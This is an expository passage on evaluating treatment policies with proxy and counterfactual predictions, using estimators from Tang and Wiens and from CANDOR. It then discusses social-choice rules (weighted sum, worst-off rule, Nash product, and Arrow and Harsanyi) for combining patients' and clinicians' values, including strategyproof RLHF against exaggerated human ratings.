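For a party value, the evaluator needs the average prediction to be right, even if many individual predictions are wrong. Relatives of brain tumour patients in *Do neurooncological patients and their significant others agree on quality of life* often misjudged an individual's pain or fatigue, but their average ratings were within 5 points of the patients'. In *Health‐related quality of life in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, by contrast, caregivers were fairly good at telling which patients were better off, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78, but their average score was 61 and the patients' was 67. An evaluator who used the caregivers' scores instead would get an average 6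 points too low, however many families took part.

Clinicians are not necessarily worse than relatives at rating a patient's quality of life. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) found that home-care nurses' ratings were more closely related to patients' own reports than family members' ratings were. *Evaluating the quality of life of cancer patients*, which compared four kinds of rater, found no general reason to prefer relatives to professionals.

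### Adding predictions as extra data

In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) study how to combine real results with predictions for actions not taken, called counterfactual annotations. For a patient who received L, the annotation would be a prediction of how the same patient would have rated H.

Adding each prediction to the record as if it came from a new patient can give a wrong estimate even if the predictions are perfect. In the paper's example, two kinds of case are equally common. One always earns a reward of 1 and the other always earns 0, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The record contains one case of each kind. Adding a correct prediction for the case that earns 1 makes that kind two thirds of the record, which raises the estimated value to 2/3.

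Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's total weight of 1 between the real rating and the predictions for that patient:

V = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_a w_i(a) × [π_candidate(a) / π⁺(a)] × c_i(a)

Here c_i(a) is patient i's real rating if they received treatment *a*, and the prediction otherwise. The weights w_i(a) add up to 1 for each patient, and π⁺(a) is the share of the weighted record that concerns treatment *a*. If the evaluator has a prediction for every untried treatment and weights all treatments equally, the formula becomes much simpler:

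V = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_a π_candidate(a) × c_i(a)

Suppose clinicians in the worked example correctly predict that patients would give L a 5, but predict a 7 for H when patients would give it a 9. Under policy B, each of the 80 patients who received L contributes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.0. Each of the 20 who received H contributes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.0. The patients' estimated value of B is therefore 0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × 7.0 = 6.2, although the true value is 7.0.

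The error comes from the predictions, which are 2 points too low. They supply 80% of the information about H, and B gives H half the time, so the estimate is 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.8 points too low. More episodes would not reduce this error.

With accurate predictions, the method can work very well. Tang and Wiens tested it on simulated sepsis patients whose returns ranged from −1 to 1, using 50 records of 1,000 episodes each:

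| Predictions | Typical error | Rank correlation of policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Perfect, added as new episodes | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Perfect, with the weights above | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Weighted, but assuming the logged policy continues | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| The same, after a correction for that assumption | 0.028 | 0.98 |

The last two rows address a problem with longer episodes, where a prediction has to cover everything that follows the untried action, with the candidate policy making all later decisions. Clinicians would find it easier to imagine their usual treatment continuing. To correct for this, Tang and Wiens use the record to estimate how much outcomes would differ between the two courses of treatment, and subtract that difference from each prediction.

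### CANDOR's three estimators

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of adding predictions to the doubly robust method, which uses weighted real ratings to correct a reward model's estimate. The formulas below leave out the patient's situation for simplicity. R is a reward model fitted only to real ratings, and R⁺ is one fitted to both real ratings and predictions. R(π_candidate) is the model's estimated average reward under the candidate policy. ρ(a) is the ordinary importance weight, and ρ⁺(a) is π_candidate(a) / π⁺(a).

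- **Predictions in the reward model only (DM⁺-IS):** V = (1/N) Σ_i [R⁺(π_candidate) + ρ(a_i) × (r_i − R⁺(a_i))]
- **Predictions in the correction only (DM-IS⁺):** V = (1/N) Σ_i [R(π_candidate) + Σ_a w_i(a) × ρ⁺(a) × (c_i(a) − R(a))]
- **Predictions in both (DM⁺-IS⁺):** V = (1/N) Σ_i [R⁺(π_candidate) + Σ_a w_i(a) × ρ⁺(a) × (c_i(a) − R⁺(a))]

In the worked example, R⁺ averages 20 real ratings of 9 and 80 predictions of 7, so its value for H is (20 × 9 + 80 × 7) / 100 = 7.4. Its value for L is 5, which is correct. The first estimator starts at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7.4 = 6.2, the same wrong figure as before. But each of the 20 real ratings of H is 1.6 points above the model's value of 7.4 and has an importance weight of 2.5. The correction adds 20 × 2.5 × 1.6 / 100 = 0.8, which brings the estimate to 7.0.

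| Where the predictions enter | Starting estimate | Correction | Patients' value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 6.2 | +0.8 | 7.0 |
| Correction only | 7.0 | −0.8 | 6.2 |
| Both | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |

In the second row, the reward model was already right, and the correction made it wrong. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the last two estimators always have the same bias on average. If every untried treatment has a prediction and the weights are equal, both estimators give the same result as Tang and Wiens's method.

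The first estimator works for any value h that the reward model gives H. The starting estimate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × h = 2.5 + 0.5h, and the correction is 0.2 × 2.5 × (9 − h) = 4.5 − 0.5h, so they add up to 7.0 whatever h is. In general, the importance weights make the average correction equal to the reward model's average error under the candidate policy.

This proof assumes that the evaluator knows the importance weights and that the logged policy sometimes took every action the candidate policy might take. She should also fit the reward model to different episodes from those used for the correction. The worked example uses the same episodes for both, but this causes no error because exactly 20 of the 100 patients received H.

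### Why accurate predictions still help

Accurate predictions make the estimate vary less from one record to the next. When 25 of 100 patients happened to receive H, ordinary importance sampling estimated the patients' value of B as 7.97. With clinicians' predictions in the reward model, including a 7 for H, the same record gives an estimate of 7.19. A prediction of 1 for H would have given 7.75, and the correct prediction of 9 would have given exactly 7.0.

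In this example, the evaluator could also have fitted the reward model to real ratings alone, because all patients agree about H. Predictions are more useful when a treatment has only a few real ratings, or when those ratings vary widely.

### Experiments with imperfect predictions

In Mandyam and colleagues' simulation of a phone app that encourages people to walk, random errors in the predictions made little difference to any estimator. Consistent errors in one direction made the two estimators that use predictions in the correction less accurate, but hardly affected the one that uses them only in the reward model. Proxies who consistently rate patients too low, as many do in dementia studies, are therefore a greater problem than proxies who are inconsistent.

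A simpler simulation confirmed that adding predictions as new patients can increase error. Even with perfect predictions, this approach had a typical error of 0.317, compared with 0.108 for the standard doubly robust method without predictions.

In a sepsis simulation, Mandyam and colleagues also gave the estimators poor reward models. The estimator that used predictions only in the reward model had the lowest error or close to it. The conditions of the proof did not always hold, because in three of the six logged policies the simulated doctors never used at least one treatment that the candidate policy needed. They averaged the results over all six policies, so the effect of the missing treatments is unclear.

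Their last experiment used 652 real hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip. The reward was 1 if the patient's potassium level was in the normal range two hours later, and 0 otherwise. The logged policy was the dosing of patients without kidney disease, and the candidate policy was the dosing of patients with it. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model, predicted the results of doses that patients had not received. With 100 predictions, the estimator that used them only in the reward model had the lowest error of all the methods, and Tang and Wiens's method had the highest.

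This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers took the "true" value of the candidate policy from the patients with kidney disease, whose bodies handle potassium differently. Some of the measured error may therefore reflect that difference rather than a fault in an estimator. The researchers also had to estimate the importance weights.

Tang and Wiens simulated their predictions, and Mandyam and colleagues used simulations and o1, so neither study used clinicians' predictions. A laboratory value is also probably easier to predict than a patient's satisfaction.

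### When real ratings cannot correct the predictions

Suppose policy A had given everyone L. The record would contain 100 real ratings of 5 and no ratings of H. If clinicians predicted 7 for H, all three of CANDOR's estimators would put the patients' value of B at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.0, which is one point too low. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the clinicians' predictions, because there are no real ratings of H to correct them. It is still better than the estimate from ordinary importance sampling, which would leave H out and return 2.5.

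The evaluator cannot safely judge that guess by how well clinicians predict ratings of other treatments. Here they predict the ratings of L perfectly but are 2 points off on H, so their accuracy on L would make her too confident in their prediction for H.

A similar problem arises with patients who cannot rate anything, such as those with severe dementia. If an evaluator corrects proxies' ratings for these patients using errors measured among patients who can still answer, the correction may be too small. Engel and colleagues found that the gap between patients' ratings and proxies' own views was 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia and 1.28 in severe dementia, although the figure for severe dementia comes from only four comparisons.

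Wrong importance weights also cause errors. If the evaluator believed policy A gave H to 25% of patients rather than 20%, she would weight H by 2.0 instead of 2.5. The correction would shrink from 0.8 to 0.64, and the estimate would be 6.84. Mandyam and colleagues' proof covers single decisions, so it does not directly apply to a treatment with many steps.

### Whose value the estimate measures

"Unbiased" means unbiased for the party whose real ratings are in the record. Suppose the evaluator asks clinicians how good each treatment is and mistakes their answers, 8 for L and 4 for H, for predictions of what patients would say. The reward model then gives L a 5.6 and H a 5.0, so the starting estimate for B is 5.3. The patients' real ratings raise this by 1.7, to 7.0 again.

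The estimate is correct for patients but no longer reflects the clinicians' opinion, because the method corrected a difference in values as if it were a prediction error. If the record had contained clinicians' ratings instead, the same estimator would have returned the clinicians' value of 6.0. The estimator can correct poor predictions of one party's ratings, but it cannot settle a conflict between two parties.

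Using the clinicians' opinions as extra data would be worse. Tang and Wiens's formula would return 5.3, which is lower than either party's value of B. This is because most of the information about L would come from patients, who dislike L, and most of the information about H would come from clinicians, who dislike H. The evaluator should therefore store clinicians' own judgements separately from their predictions, and use the judgements only to estimate the clinicians' party value.

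### When several clinicians predict differently

If one clinician predicts that a patient would give H a 6 and another predicts a 9, the evaluator should first check that both answered the same question, since one may have given their own opinion. If both were predicting the patient's rating, at least one is wrong, and the patient's actual rating can show which. The evaluator can also ask clinicians to predict the ratings of patients who received H, without showing them those ratings, and calculate each clinician's average error and how much the errors vary.

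Averaging the predictions does not remove an error that all the clinicians share. Proxies may also disagree because they use different reference points. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* describes a Dutch study that found little agreement between care staff and relatives. The study's researchers suggested that staff compare a resident with other residents, while relatives compare the resident with how he or she used to be. Averaging two such views may not give an answer close to the resident's own.

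For treatments with real ratings, the evaluator can use clinicians' predictions in the reward model. Mandyam and colleagues recommend giving less weight to predictions known to be poor, so she can give less weight to clinicians who have predicted badly. If she sets the weights using separate episodes, poor weights make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

When nobody has received a treatment, the evaluator should calculate the result under each clinician's prediction instead of relying on the average. If policy A had given everyone L, a prediction of 6 for H would put the patients' value of B at 5.5, and a prediction of 9 would put it at 7.0. Patients value A at 5.0, so they would prefer B under either prediction, and whenever their true rating of H is above 5. The clinicians disagree only about how much patients would gain from B. If a third clinician predicted a 4, it would also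 be unclear which policy patients prefer, and the evaluator would need real ratings of H from a small trial to find out.

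## Rules for combining the parties' values

The evaluator now estimates that patients value policy A at 5.8 and policy B at 7.0, and that clinicians value A at 7.2 and B at 6.0. If the clinicians' role is only to give evidence about risks, she can pass that evidence to the patients and follow the ratings they give after seeing it. If both parties are entitled to influence the choice, she needs an aggregation rule, which turns several parties' values into one score or choice.

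### Four rules

In this table, V_p is the patients' value, V_c is the clinicians' value and w is the patients' weight.

| Rule | Formula | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with w = 0.5 | w × V_p + (1 − w) × V_c | 6.5 | 6.5 | Tie |
| Worst-off party | The lower of V_p and V_c | 5.8 | 6.0 | B |
| Nash product, with a fallback of 4 | (V_p − 4) × (V_c − 4) | 5.76 | 6.00 | B |
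| Minimum standard of 6 | V_p and V_c must both be at least 6 | Fails | Passes | B |

A weighted sum counts a one-point gain the same however well off the party already is. Moving from A to B changes the score by 1.2w − 1.2(1 − w), where w is the patients' weight, so B scores higher whenever w is above one half. Critics object that a large enough gain for one party can outweigh any loss to another. The rule also favours extreme policies. If the hospital could choose any mix of treatments, it would give everyone H at a weight of 0.51 and everyone L at 0.49. *FairDICE* (2025), a method for training policies on recorded data, uses other rules, partly on the grounds that weighted sums cannot express a concern for fairness.

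Under the worst-off rule, a policy's score is its value to the party that values it least. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle for the basic institutions of a society, arguing that people who did not know their own place in it would want to protect the lowest position. The best mix under this rule gives H to 37.5% of patients, which both parties value at 6.5. But raising the patients' value from 7.0 to 9.0 would not improve a policy's score if the clinicians' value stayed at 6.0. A variant called leximin would count that gain, because it compares the next-worst-off party whenever the worst-off are equal. Under both versions, a very large gain for one party cannot make up for a small loss to the worst-off party.

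The Nash product multiplies the parties' gains over a fallback, which is what each would have without an agreement. It therefore compares options by the proportional change in each party's gain. Moving from A to B multiplies the patients' gain by 1.67, from 1.8 to 3.0, and the clinicians' gain by 0.625, from 3.2 to 2.0. The product rises from 5.76 to 6.0, so B ranks higher.

The choice of fallback can reverse this result. If the clinicians' fallback were 5 instead of 4, A would win by 3.96 to 3.00, and any clinician fallback above 4.2 would be enough for A to win. A party with a good alternative therefore gets more of what it wants. That may be reasonable in a business negotiation, but it is hard to defend when a patient's alternative is an untreated illness. The formula also requires every party to be above its fallback, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

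These three rules are closely related. Zhong and colleagues describe a family of rules that, for two parties, has the formula

W = ((V_p^α + V_c^α) / 2)^(1/α)

When α = 1, this rule gives the plain average. As α approaches 0, it ranks policies the same way as the Nash product with a fallback of zero, and as α becomes very negative, its result approaches the value of the worst-off party. An evaluator who finds the average too harsh and the worst-off rule too rigid can choose an α in between.

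A minimum standard reflects the idea that some ways of treating a party are unacceptable, however much others gain. In the example, it decides between the policies only if it is set above 5.8 and no higher than 6.0. At 5.5 both policies pass and at 6.5 neither does, so the evaluator needs a second rule. A sharp limit also requires more precise estimates than she has. B's estimate of 6.0 would just meet a standard of 6.0, but the typical error in that estimate is 0.25.

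A veto goes further and lets a party block a policy. If each party could veto any change that lowered its value, clinicians would block a move from A to B and patients would block a move from B to A, so the hospital would keep whichever policy it already had. Vetoes make more sense for particular acts, such as a patient refusing an operation or a clinician declining to give a drug she thinks is dangerous.

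These rules are for combining the values of different parties, and an evaluator should be wary of applying them to aspects of care such as comfort and safety. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) criticises researchers who treat one person's objectives as separate people and hold a vote among them. The resulting compromise may not be what the person wants, and a patient can decide for herself how much comfort to trade for safety.

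### What each rule assumes about comparing welfare

Clinicians' scores can change even when their opinions do not. A strict group might score everything one point lower, or a one-point difference from a cautious group might mean as much as a two-point difference from patients.

| Change to the clinicians' scale | Equal-weight sum | Worst-off party | Nash product, fallback converted too |
|---|---|---|---|
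| None | Tie | B | B |
| Every rating is 1 point lower | Tie | A | B |
| One clinician point equals two patient points | A | B | B |

(The last row uses the conversion from the two shared cases, which puts the clinicians' values at 8.4 and 6.0.)

The sum requires the evaluator to compare differences, such as whether the patients' gain is larger than the clinicians' loss. The worst-off rule requires her to compare levels to determine which party is worse off. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) set out these requirements formally in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*. The Nash product requires neither comparison, but it needs a meaningful fallback for each party. It also can't take account of how much is at stake. If the patients' points stood for severe pain and the clinicians' for mild inconvenience, the product would still treat a 10% gain to either party as equally important.

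In the literature on these rules, each number is meant to measure how well off someone is. But a clinician who gives treatment H a 4 is usually judging the patient's care, not his own welfare. It is then misleading to call clinicians "the worst-off party" under policy B, and the moral case for protecting the worst-off does not apply to them. It does apply to a caregiver who loses sleep because of the treatment, or to a nurse who has to work longer shifts.

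### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

An evaluator could try to avoid comparing welfare by using only each party's ranking of the policies, but majority voting on those rankings can fail to produce a consistent order. Suppose patients rank three policies X, Y, Z, clinicians rank them Y, Z, X, and caregivers rank them Z, X, Y. Two of the three parties prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

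The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting method has some such defect when there are at least three options. No rule can always produce a consistent ranking and also meet four conditions, which Sen (2008), in *Social choice*, lists as the core of the result:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- **The Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers X to Y, the rule ranks X above Y.
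- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no one person's preferences always prevail.

Borda scores, for example, violate independence, which is why adding a near-copy of H could move H ahead of L.

Asking for numbers instead of rankings does not by itself solve the problem. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if each person's numbers measure the strength of their own preferences but cannot be compared with another person's.

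If the evaluator may stretch or shift each party's scale freely, the clinicians' loss of 1.2 could equally be 0.1 or 100. She can use only the fact that patients prefer B and clinicians prefer A. If her rule chose B, it would favor the patients, and swapping the parties' names would make it favor the clinicians on the same information. A rule that treats the parties alike must therefore tie any two policies they disagree about. Suppose patients value another policy, C, at 6.0 and clinicians value it at 7.4. The parties disagree about B and C, so B ties with C, and A already ties with B. A consistent ranking would then have to tie A with C, even though both parties prefer C to A.

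Blackorby and Bossert conclude that the most promising way out is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. They consider rules that treat people alike, favour any change that helps someone and harms nobody, ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, and don't always prefer the more unequal of two distributions. If both levels and differences of welfare are comparable, only leximin and the sum, with some freedom in breaking ties, meet these four conditions. Only the sum remains if tiny changes in welfare must also never cause a jump in the ranking. If only levels are comparable, only leximin meets the first four conditions.

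These last results apply only when there are at least three people. With two, the condition about unaffected people adds no restriction beyond the other conditions, and more rules remain possible. An evaluator with only patients and clinicians therefore can't cite these results as proof that she must use one rule or the other.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for the weighted sum comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns choices between gambles, and a policy is a gamble in this sense, since A gives a patient an 80% chance of L and a 20% chance of H. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the conditions:

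1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility. This means that each outcome has a number, called its utility, and the value of a gamble is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities.
2. Whoever chooses for the group also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. The chooser respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is she, and if some prefer one and nobody objects, she prefers it too.

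It follows that the chooser's value W for any gamble is

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + a_nU_n + b

where U_i is person i's expected utility, each a_i is a positive weight and b is a constant. The reasoning is fairly simple. By the third condition, the chooser's value can depend only on the individuals' values. By the first two, a half-and-half mixture of two gambles has a value halfway between theirs, for her and for everyone else. Only a straight-line relation keeps all the halfway points in step, and that is a weighted sum.

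The worst-off rule, applied to party values, violates the second condition. It scores "everyone gets L" at 5 and "everyone gets H" at 4, but scores the mixture of the two with 37.5% H at 6.5. Under expected utility, a gamble can't be worth more than its best outcome, which here scores 5.

Whether this counts against the worst-off rule is disputed. Mongin and Pivato recount an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Suppose two people need something that only one can have. Giving it to the first person for certain and tossing a coin produce the same total, so the sum ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance, and concluded that the second condition is wrong for social choices. Harsanyi replied that society should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals, and Sen answered that this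 assumes the point in dispute.

Accepting all three conditions does little to determine the weights. With two parties, the theorem allows weights of 0.5 each or 0.9 and 0.1, and Harsanyi recognised that different observers would arrive at different weights.

Sen also questioned whether the sum measures total well-being, since expected utilities come from choices between gambles. They therefore reflect how people feel about risk, which may not match how well off they are. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the theorem's relevance to ethics. They start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and assume that it can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

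The gap is even wider for ratings, because a score from 1 to 10 does not come from choices between gambles. Policy B gives patients a 5 or a 9 with equal chance, so its party value is 7.0, the same as for a certain 7. If patients would prefer a certain 6 to this gamble, the average overstates what B is worth to them.

Harsanyi's argument also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people differ in both their values and their beliefs, no chooser who ranks gambles by expected utility can always respect their unanimous preferences. Suppose a new policy has two possible outcomes. In the first, patients gain 5 points and clinicians lose 6. In the second, clinicians gain 5 and patients lose 6. Patients think the first has a 60% chance, and clinicians think the second does. Each party expects to gain 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 points, so both support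 the policy, even though one of them is certain to lose more than the other gains.

Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". It could easily arise between patients and clinicians, who often disagree about both prognosis and what matters. The evaluator can avoid it by first settling the probabilities, as far as the evidence allows, and then asking both parties to value the same risks.

### Averaging first or combining first

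The worst-off rule favoured B because it compared the parties' averages. The evaluator could instead take the lower of the two ratings in each episode and then average those. Every episode with L then scores 5, the patient's rating, and every episode with H scores 4, the clinician's:

- Policy A: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8
- Policy B: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5

Now A wins. The Nash product reverses in the same way. With a fallback of 4, an episode with L scores 1 × 4 = 4 and an episode with H scores 5 × 0 = 0.

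| Rule | Average first: A, B | Combine within each episode first: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 6.5, 6.5 | 6.5, 6.5 |
| Worst-off party | 5.8, 6.0 | 4.8, 4.5 |
| Nash product | 5.76, 6.00 | 3.2, 2.0 |

Averaging each party's ratings across episodes first shows which party fares worse under the policy as a whole, and it lets a party's good episodes make up for its bad ones. Combining the parties' ratings within each episode first shows how satisfied the less satisfied party is in a typical episode. Policy B scores well by the first method because each party gets the treatment it prefers half the time. It scores badly by the second because no single episode is a compromise, and the lower rating is lowest in the episodes with H.

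In reinforcement learning, averaging first gives the "scalarised expected return" and combining first gives the "expected scalarised return". Economists call these *ex ante* and *ex post* evaluation. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates the difference with two people who live at opposite ends of a street two units long. If a coin toss decides whose house a facility is built beside, each person expects to travel one unit, so the coin toss is as good *ex ante* as building at the midpoint. But one of them always has to travel two units, so the coin toss is twice as bad *ex post*.

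*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* recommends combining the values within each run of a policy before averaging across runs when only one run matters to the person concerned, such as a patient with a single chance at treatment. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the same point. Both discuss one patient who cares about several things. Because she is treated only once, milder side effects in a later treatment cannot make up for severe ones.

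The reasoning applies only partly to a conflict between parties. Clinicians treat many patients and may accept a policy that gives them the outcome they prefer often enough. If the hospital wants every course of treatment to be tolerable to both the patient and the clinician, it should combine their values for each course before averaging across courses. If it wants a fair balance between the two groups over a year, it should average each group's values before combining them. Neither calculation measures inequality among patients. Under policy B, half of the patients would rate their treatment 5 and the other half 9, so the evaluator also has to check the spread of the patients' own ratings.

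Combining first can also favor an option that everyone expects to be worse. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides which of two people gets the larger amount. One option pays 81 and 9, the other 64 and 25. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second. But suppose the rule adds the square roots of the amounts, which gives more weight to whoever has less. Whichever way the coin lands, the first option then scores 9 + 3 = 12 and the second 8 + 5 = 13.

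Averaging first requires only each party's average, while combining first requires both parties to rate the same episodes, so missing forms affect it more. If no forms are missing, the evaluator can easily estimate the result of combining first for a candidate policy by treating the lower rating in each episode as the only one and applying the usual importance weights.

Finding the best policy is much harder, because standard algorithms plan by splitting a return into current and future rewards, and most rules other than the weighted sum don't allow this split. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even approximately maximising the average Nash welfare of episodes is computationally intractable in general. In experiments, however, their algorithm found better policies than methods based on weighted sums.

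### Learning the parties' rewards and then applying a rule

Zhong and colleagues combine these rules with learning from comparisons. Their method needs a record of which party made each comparison, and it has three steps:

1. Estimate a separate reward function for each party. The parties share a description of what matters in an answer or treatment, but each gives those features its own importance. Everyone's data help to build the shared description.
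2. Work out a range of reward functions for each party that are plausible given its comparisons.
3. Score each policy by its welfare under the least favourable plausible rewards, and choose the policy with the highest score. The welfare rule can be the average, the Nash product or the worst-off party.

If the comparisons cover the features of the best policy well, the chosen policy's shortfall from the best one provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per party. The rate is the same for all three rules, so the choice between them can be made on moral grounds. With the Nash rule, the chosen policy is also approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy could make one party much better off without making another worse off.

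In a simulation with 24 parties, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately, and much closer than pooling. Pooling did badly even when the researchers gave every party equal total weight, because a single reward function could not represent three groups with different preferences. However, the simulated parties shared the simple common structure that the method assumes.

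The guarantees also assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that raters answer honestly. The researcher must also choose a zero point for the rewards, because comparisons do not determine it. Suppose option X gives two parties rewards of 1 and 6, and option Y gives them 3 and 3. Y has the higher Nash product, 9 to 6. Adding 10 to every reward would not change any comparison, but X would then have the higher product, 176 to 169.

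Allowing for uncertainty can also change the verdict. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator is sure about L, which A gave to 80 patients, but knows each party's rating of H only to within a point. The least favourable ratings of H are 8 from patients and 3 from clinicians:

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Worst-off party | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Nash product | 4.80 | 3.75 |

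All three rules now favour A because it relies less on the uncertain treatment. This caution is sensible when deciding what to give patients tomorrow, but it biases the estimate of what the parties want towards whatever the hospital already does most often.

Zhong and colleagues also consider circular preferences, like the majority's preferences among X, Y and Z. Rewards cannot represent these, because X would need a higher reward than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. So they average the parties' preferences for each pair of options, giving each party equal weight however many comparisons it made. They then look for a "von Neumann winner", the same kind of unbeaten random mixture that Nash learning from human feedback chooses. For X, Y and Z, this mixture picks each option with a probability of one third.

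With enough data, the estimated mixture loses to any rival by at most a small margin. If each party's own preferences are consistent, it also rarely picks an option that every party would agree to replace with the same alternative. But the method does not use strength of preference, and it can't settle a dispute between two parties who always disagree. If patients always choose H and clinicians always choose L, every mixture of H and L is a von Neumann winner.

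### Exaggerated ratings

Raters who know how the evaluator will use their scores may be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose the clinicians report a 1 for treatment H instead of the 4 they believe it deserves. Their value for A falls to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, and their value for B falls to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Under equal weights, the two policies were tied, but now A scores 6.2 and B scores 5.75, so the clinicians get the policy they prefer.

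The worst-off rule doesn't protect against the same lie, which lowers B's score from 6.0 to 4.5 and leaves A's at 5.8. If patients then retaliate by rating L 1 and H 10, while clinicians rate L 10 and H 1, the two policies tie again at 5.5 under equal weights. The ratings then show only which treatment each party prefers, and the evaluator can't tell from them alone whether a 1 is a lie or sincere alarm.

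Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study misreporting by raters who compare options. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. Zhong and colleagues' method is not strategyproof, and neither is MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a language model to serve the worst-off group.

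One example has two raters and two options. The first rater cares only about one feature, say comfort, and the second only about another, say safety. Option *a* scores 1/2 on both features, and option *b* scores 3/4 on comfort and 0 on safety. If both raters answer honestly, *a* wins with a total reward of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike safety as much as she likes comfort, her reported reward for *a* drops from 1/2 to 0, and *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. In a more extreme case, a single rater who disagrees with everyone else can bring average welfare almost to zero by exaggerating about a feature nobody cares about.

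A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater or only ever choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can be terrible for everybody else, and choosing between two fixed options fails when both are bad.

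An evaluator choosing between only policies A and B is in the second situation. She can ask each party which one it prefers, and nobody gains by lying. But patients will say B and clinicians will say A, and to avoid exaggeration she has to give up all information about how much each party cares.

As a compromise, the researchers propose estimating how much each rater cares about each feature, taking the median across raters, and choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. Raters can't easily shift a median by exaggerating. If five raters give a treatment 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the rater who gave the 2 switches to a 1.

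The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates leave room for manipulation. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover every policy that might result, not just the best one. The proof also requires the available policies to allow every combination of features within a certain range. This condition would fail if, for example, every more comfortable treatment were also riskier, which is the conflict in the worked example.

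Protection still reduces welfare somewhat. The guaranteed bound on the loss has one part that shrinks as the number of raters grows and another that shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. The first part depends on the median being close to the average, which it would not be if a minority had far more at stake than everyone else, as with the students who needed to hear about Pell Grants.

Medians do not protect against exaggeration by a whole party. If 60 clinicians all give H the same rating, and 40 patients also rate it, the median is the clinicians' rating, whatever ratings the patients give. Taking a median within each party limits the influence of a few extreme members, but the evaluator then has two medians, with no middle value to choose. Some simpler precautions may help more, such as collecting ratings before anyone knows which candidate policy they will affect, and checking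 whether a party's ratings suddenly become more extreme once its members learn what is at stake.

### Where the weights come from

Zhong and colleagues take the list of parties and their weights as given, and neither can be calculated from the ratings. Even equal weights are a choice. If the hospital counted doctors and nurses as separate parties that both value A at 7.2 and B at 6.0, equal weights would give clinical staff two thirds of the influence, and A would win, as it did when the ratings were pooled. If the hospital instead weighted each party by its number of people, 100 patients and 5 clinicians would give patients a weight of 95%, and B would win easily.

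A **survey** of stakeholders is the cheapest way to get weights. The evaluator might ask people to divide 100 points of influence between patients and clinicians. But the result depends on who answers. If patients would give their own side 70 points and clinicians would give patients 40, a sample of 30 patients and 70 clinicians produces an average of 49 for patients, and A wins. With 70 patients and 30 clinicians, the average is 61, and B wins. The evaluator therefore has to decide how much each group's answers should count before the survey can produce weights. People may also answer without considering how the weights would affect anyone's treatment.

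In **choice experiments**, respondents see how pairs of policies would affect each party and choose one policy from each pair. The evaluator then uses a statistical model to estimate what trade-offs they accept. Suppose they would accept a loss of up to 2 points for clinicians in return for a gain of 1 point for patients. Then w × 1 = (1 − w) × 2, so w is 2/3, and B wins. By varying how well off each party is to begin with, the evaluator can also test whether a weighted sum fits the answers. If respondents care more about a point when the party is badly off, their choices are closer to the worst-off rule or the Nash product. But "2 points for clinicians" means little to most people, so the experiment has to describe real effects, and the results may depend on the descriptions. The evaluator also still has to decide whose choices to count.

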